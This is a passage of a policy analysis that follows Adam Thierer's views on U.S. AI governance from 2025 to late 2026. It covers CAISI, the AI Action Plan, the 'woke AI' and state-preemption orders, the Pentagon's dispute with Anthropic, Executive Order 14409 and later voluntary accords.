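The administration then kept the institute without waiting for a law. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". As before, the center would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave it the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary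 regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Lutnick changed the center's purpose by announcement, just as Biden's officials had created it without a statute. This was not what Thierer had recommended. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) nevertheless listed the change among the administration's steps to reverse Biden's approach, and noted the center's greater focus on innovation.

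On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously advanced a bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor was Jay Obernolte, the Republican whom Thierer had credited with the idea of regulating AI's outcomes. The bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, compared with an appropriation of up to $10 million in 2026. Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because he didn't yet know how much the center needed. The bill still had to go to the House floor.

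By November, the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political interference with the center's findings, though others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money. The administration had also renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

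These troubles support Thierer's argument for a statute, though he wanted one mainly to limit the institute's powers. A law could also protect the center by giving it a fixed mission and a duty to publish. The law could not guarantee good leadership, and Congress would still have to fund the center each year.

### Ending one decree with another

Thierer had criticized Biden for making policy by decree, but he welcomed the revocation even though Trump had also acted by decree. He distinguished the two by arguing that Biden had "sought to unilaterally empower" agencies to think about regulating AI, whereas Trump was trying to constrain them.

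This is a good answer for the reporting duty, because a president needs authority from Congress to demand information from a private company, but not to withdraw an earlier president's demand. It is less convincing for the rest of the 2023 order, most of which told agencies to study AI or write guidance. Trump's order also told agencies what to do, and he could hardly have revoked Biden's instructions in any other way. His order expressly preserves any authority that Congress has given agencies, so the Federal Trade Commission could still pursue a deceptive AI company under the same law as before. Trump changed how he wanted agencies to use their powers, and a successor could change that again.

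Thierer had made this point in his March 2024 testimony. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. But new presidents don't always revoke their predecessors' orders. Nextgov noted in November 2024 that some of Trump's first-term AI orders were still in force after almost four years under Biden, who had built on one of them in his own rules for agencies.

On 21 January 2025 Trump said he wouldn't rescind Biden's order on data centers, adding that it sounded "like something that I would like". But he revoked it on 23 July, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

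Trump's order of 23 January is as easy to revoke as Biden's was. Thierer did not say so in his article that week, although his argument that Congress should authorize the AI Safety Institute applies equally to the light-touch policy he was praising. By mid-2025 R Street was warning of limits to what the administration could achieve through executive orders.

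## July 2025 to late 2026: the AI Action Plan and Trump's later AI orders

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline Trump had set in January. The 23-page plan grouped its recommendations for federal agencies under three pillars. To speed up innovation, officials wanted wider use of AI, more training for workers and support for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. To build infrastructure, they proposed faster permits for data centers and the energy projects that power them. The third pillar, diplomacy and security, included countering Chinese influence over international AI rules. The plan was not a law and by itself put no duties on AI companies.

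Thierer welcomed the plan the same day in the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. He liked a passage calling for a "try-first" culture for AI across American industry, which he said reflected permissionless innovation. He thought such language matters even without legal force because it signals to entrepreneurs and investors that the government welcomes what they build. He again offered no measure of this effect. Huddleston had used the same reasoning to criticize the 2023 order.

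Much of the plan matched what Thierer had asked for. In a March filing for the R Street Institute, he had urged the administration to protect open-source AI, remove barriers to new power plants and transmission lines, keep attracting foreign talent, and narrow the export controls that Biden had announced shortly before leaving office. He repeated that agencies should regulate what AI systems do rather than what goes into them, and he wanted NIST's work to stay voluntary. In July he wrote that the plan aligned closely with R Street's priorities, but his list of its notable recommendations included worker training and nothing on immigration.

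Thierer's main request in the filing required legislation, which the Action Plan could not supply. He asked the administration to help lawmakers preempt state AI laws or, failing that, pass a "learning period moratorium" that would limit new AI rules for a set time. As precedents, he cited a 1998 law against discriminatory state and local taxes on internet commerce and a 2004 law that kept federal regulators from overregulating private human spaceflight before the industry existed. In July he also said, as he had not in January, that a future administration could easily undo much of what Trump was doing by executive order.

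The administration kept more of Biden's approach than its rhetoric suggested. It proposed to edit NIST's AI Risk Management Framework rather than abolish it. It also called for CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to lead federal evaluation of the most capable models for national security risks. Lawfare reported that in 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with leading laboratories to test models before release. Companies took part by agreement, and nothing replaced the 2023 order's reporting requirements. Thierer raised no objection to the testing.

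### Politically neutral AI

Thierer named only one element of the plan as unnecessary regulation, a demand that AI models the government buys be "free from top-down ideological bias". Trump put that demand into an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the day the plan came out. The order required agencies to buy only large language models that followed two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma. The White House budget office had 120 days to write guidance. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the government's purchasing agency would put a standard of truthfulness into contracts,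 according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

In an analysis for the R Street Institute, Thierer and his colleague Spence Purnell argued that neutrality is a worthy goal but hard to enforce, because the order doesn't define "top-down" or "bias". Each administration could therefore read the rule its own way and target different speech. They expected a "quasi-regulatory process" that would cost developers money, and they thought the order conflicted with the administration's own belief that government should stay out of private platforms' decisions about speech. The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* quoted the pair as evidence that the idea was controversial even among AI enthusiasts.

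This is consistent with Thierer's 2023 warning about federal purchasing under Biden. He had also said in the R Street Institute's *Biden touts safety in AI order that gives feds more control* that voluntary guidelines could become a "back-door regulatory regime for AI". He was milder about Trump's order, writing with Purnell that it was unlikely to change the market for language models because it regulated neither their production nor their use. But his earlier warning was based on the government's influence as a large buyer, which applied equally in 2025. One possible defense of his milder view is that a company can give a government version of its model different instructions without retraining it, which would limit the effect on other users.

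Other critics worried about discrimination. Brookings called freedom from ideological bias a "laudable goal" but noted that models learn from data collected over decades of discrimination, and that language models had shown racial bias in mortgage underwriting. In a separate commentary on Trump's orders, Brookings asked what a ban on DEI would mean for algorithms already known to produce discriminatory results in hiring and health care. A developer who corrects such a result could be accused of encoding an ideology. Purnell and Thierer's complaint about undefined terms applies too, although they were more worried about speech.

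### Federal money and state laws

Purnell and Thierer also thought the order distracted from the more serious problem of state laws that regulate private AI. Their main example was Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination", which requires precautions before any harm occurs. A coalition of lawmakers from more than 45 states had promoted similar bills.

Purnell and Thierer endorsed another passage of the Action Plan as a better way to deal with "woke AI" than the purchasing order. It directed the budget office to work with agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding, and to limit the money if the state's rules might make the funding less effective. Thierer compared this with a ten-year pause on state AI regulation, also backed by federal money. The House had passed the pause in May as part of a budget bill, and the Senate had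 removed it that summer.

The two positions are consistent if the aim is less regulation, because a neutrality clause adds to what developers must comply with and pressure on Colorado might reduce it. Purnell and Thierer added that a state law binds others in a way that a company's political slant doesn't.

The combination is harder to defend as a view of presidential power. In both cases officials use federal money to get a result that Congress has not enacted, and the Senate had just rejected the pause on state laws. "Regulatory climate" is as vague as "ideological bias", so a later president could use it to cut funds to states that regulate AI too little. The government also has a better claim to choose the software it buys than to choose a state's laws. Thierer, though, treated the funding condition as a stopgap and still wanted Congress to settle the matter.

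On 18 September 2025 Thierer (2025) told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should bar states from regulating frontier models and the laboratories that build them. He argued that such rules impose costs on the whole country and that state officials lack the necessary expertise and classified intelligence. Under his proposal, NIST and CAISI would oversee the safety of those models, and Congress could give them more money and authority. States would also lose the power to require bias audits and impact assessments during development. They could still punish harmful uses under their general laws and decide how their police, schools and election officials use AI.

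To show the danger, Thierer cited more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Many such bills never pass, so the count is a poor measure of the burden. His evidence from Colorado is better, because Governor Jared Polis signed the state's law while warning that it would create "a complex compliance regime", and later supported a federal pause.

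Thierer also said that Congress could consider federal transparency requirements for AI safety. Depending on how lawmakers wrote them, these could overlap heavily with Biden's reporting requirements, but they would be set by statute. But he attacked a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quoted him as saying that it contained "countless new mandates" and even raised the possibility of nationalizing AI laboratories.

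Trump then asked Republicans in Congress to put a federal AI standard into the annual defense bill, and they failed to do so. On 11 December 2025 he issued an order against state AI laws instead. Reason's *Donald Trump Tries To Override State AI Regulations via Executive Order* (2025) described its main parts:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state laws.
- States with laws the administration considered onerous could lose broadband funding and other grants.
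- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain how existing federal law displaces state rules that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

Trump left out state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology called the directives "largely toothless", because a president cannot preempt state law, while Chilson thought the order "legally more watertight" than a draft leaked in November. Both can be right, since an order that claims little power is easier to defend in court. CSIS objected in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* that Trump had gone after state laws well before a durable federal framework existed to replace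 them.

The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* welcomed the order but warned that federal agencies should not use the process to expand their authority without clear permission from Congress. That warning applies most directly to the proposed disclosure standard. If a communications regulator imposed one under an old statute, it would be open to the same objection that critics made to Biden's use of the DPA. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite it.

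### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the administration considered using the DPA itself. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon said it intended neither but would not accept the restrictions. According to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, the Pentagon proposed invoking the DPA to make the company accept its terms. By the end of that week Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

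R Street argued that the two positions contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as vital to national defense and the second as a danger to it. They don't entirely contradict each other, since a military can depend on a supplier it doesn't trust, but R Street's legal point is strong. The supply-chain statute concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and officials had previously used such designations against companies with foreign ties, such as Huawei and Kaspersky. Anthropic was the first American company to be designated. R Street added that the Pentagon could have let the contract lapse, and that OpenAI won the same two restrictions that Friday.

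The threat went much further than Biden's reporting requirements, under which companies had to provide information but could still sell on their own terms. It was also closer in one respect to the Act's original purpose, since even the state attorneys general who opposed Biden accepted its use to order military materials. The Pentagon changed course without settling whether the Act also lets it remove a supplier's conditions of use.

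### Executive Order 14409

Trump's next major step, Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, looked more like Biden's policy. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, called it the first federal review framework for frontier models. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump had canceled a signing in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks campaigned against a nearly identical draft.

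The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the review. Several departments would develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft, before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom officials would help select. A separate section created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs.

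The order required nothing of developers, and its criterion was what models could do rather than the computing power used to train them. Both features met objections Thierer had made to Biden's order. But because the tests are classified, a developer may not know the threshold in advance, whereas Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was public.

Trump also included a clause under which nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The clause stops officials from citing the section as authority for a licensing system, but not from using another power to create one.

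Thierer was unpersuaded, and Lennett quoted him as calling the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and for "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". He feared that such open-ended orders would give officials more ways to control AI, including its content. He had made the same back-door argument in 2023, when Biden was president.

Other analysts read the order differently. CSIS titled its analysis *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews praised the rejection of formal licensing but worried about officials choosing "trusted partners". Just Security pointed out that the 30 days end with release to those partners,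 not to the public, so a model could stay within a small privileged circle indefinitely.

On the text alone, "light-touch" was the better description of the order, but events in June supported Thierer's view. Within two weeks of the signing, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, its newest model, from public use. Thierer told Politico that the government's vetting was "not voluntary at all"; the R Street Institute reprinted his comments in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He said the executive order had failed to bring order, and that companies out of political favor should not have to pull their models "late on a Friday afternoon".

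By 26 June the government had apparently also asked OpenAI to limit GPT 5.6 to a small group of American companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as licensing in practice and added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still not public, so it was unclear even which models were covered.

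These events support Thierer's claim that "voluntary" review can become compulsory, but they don't show that the order caused the change. The order gave officials no power to withdraw a model already on the market, so they must have relied on other authority or on pressure. Thierer also told Politico that the administration's priority seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". The request to OpenAI is evidence against that explanation, and the Foundation for American Innovation attributed the withdrawal of Fable to security fears.

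### An accord and a new Congress

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In October Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, gave a free-market view of a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies. Londono thought its path toward self-regulation was largely a positive step, but that it left other questions about governing frontier models unanswered.

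Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The next day, in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicted that Democrats would probably not pass a comprehensive AI law and would spend more effort on investigations and subpoenas than on working with the White House. The Republican Congress had not passed the national framework Thierer wanted either, so the change of party may affect its chances less than his forecast implies.

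Thierer expected states to keep adding their own AI laws if there was no federal one. He predicted more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, a new wave of laws on robots, and stricter conditions for building data centers. He thought small companies that build AI applications would bear much of the cost, and that the future of open-source AI was now in doubt.
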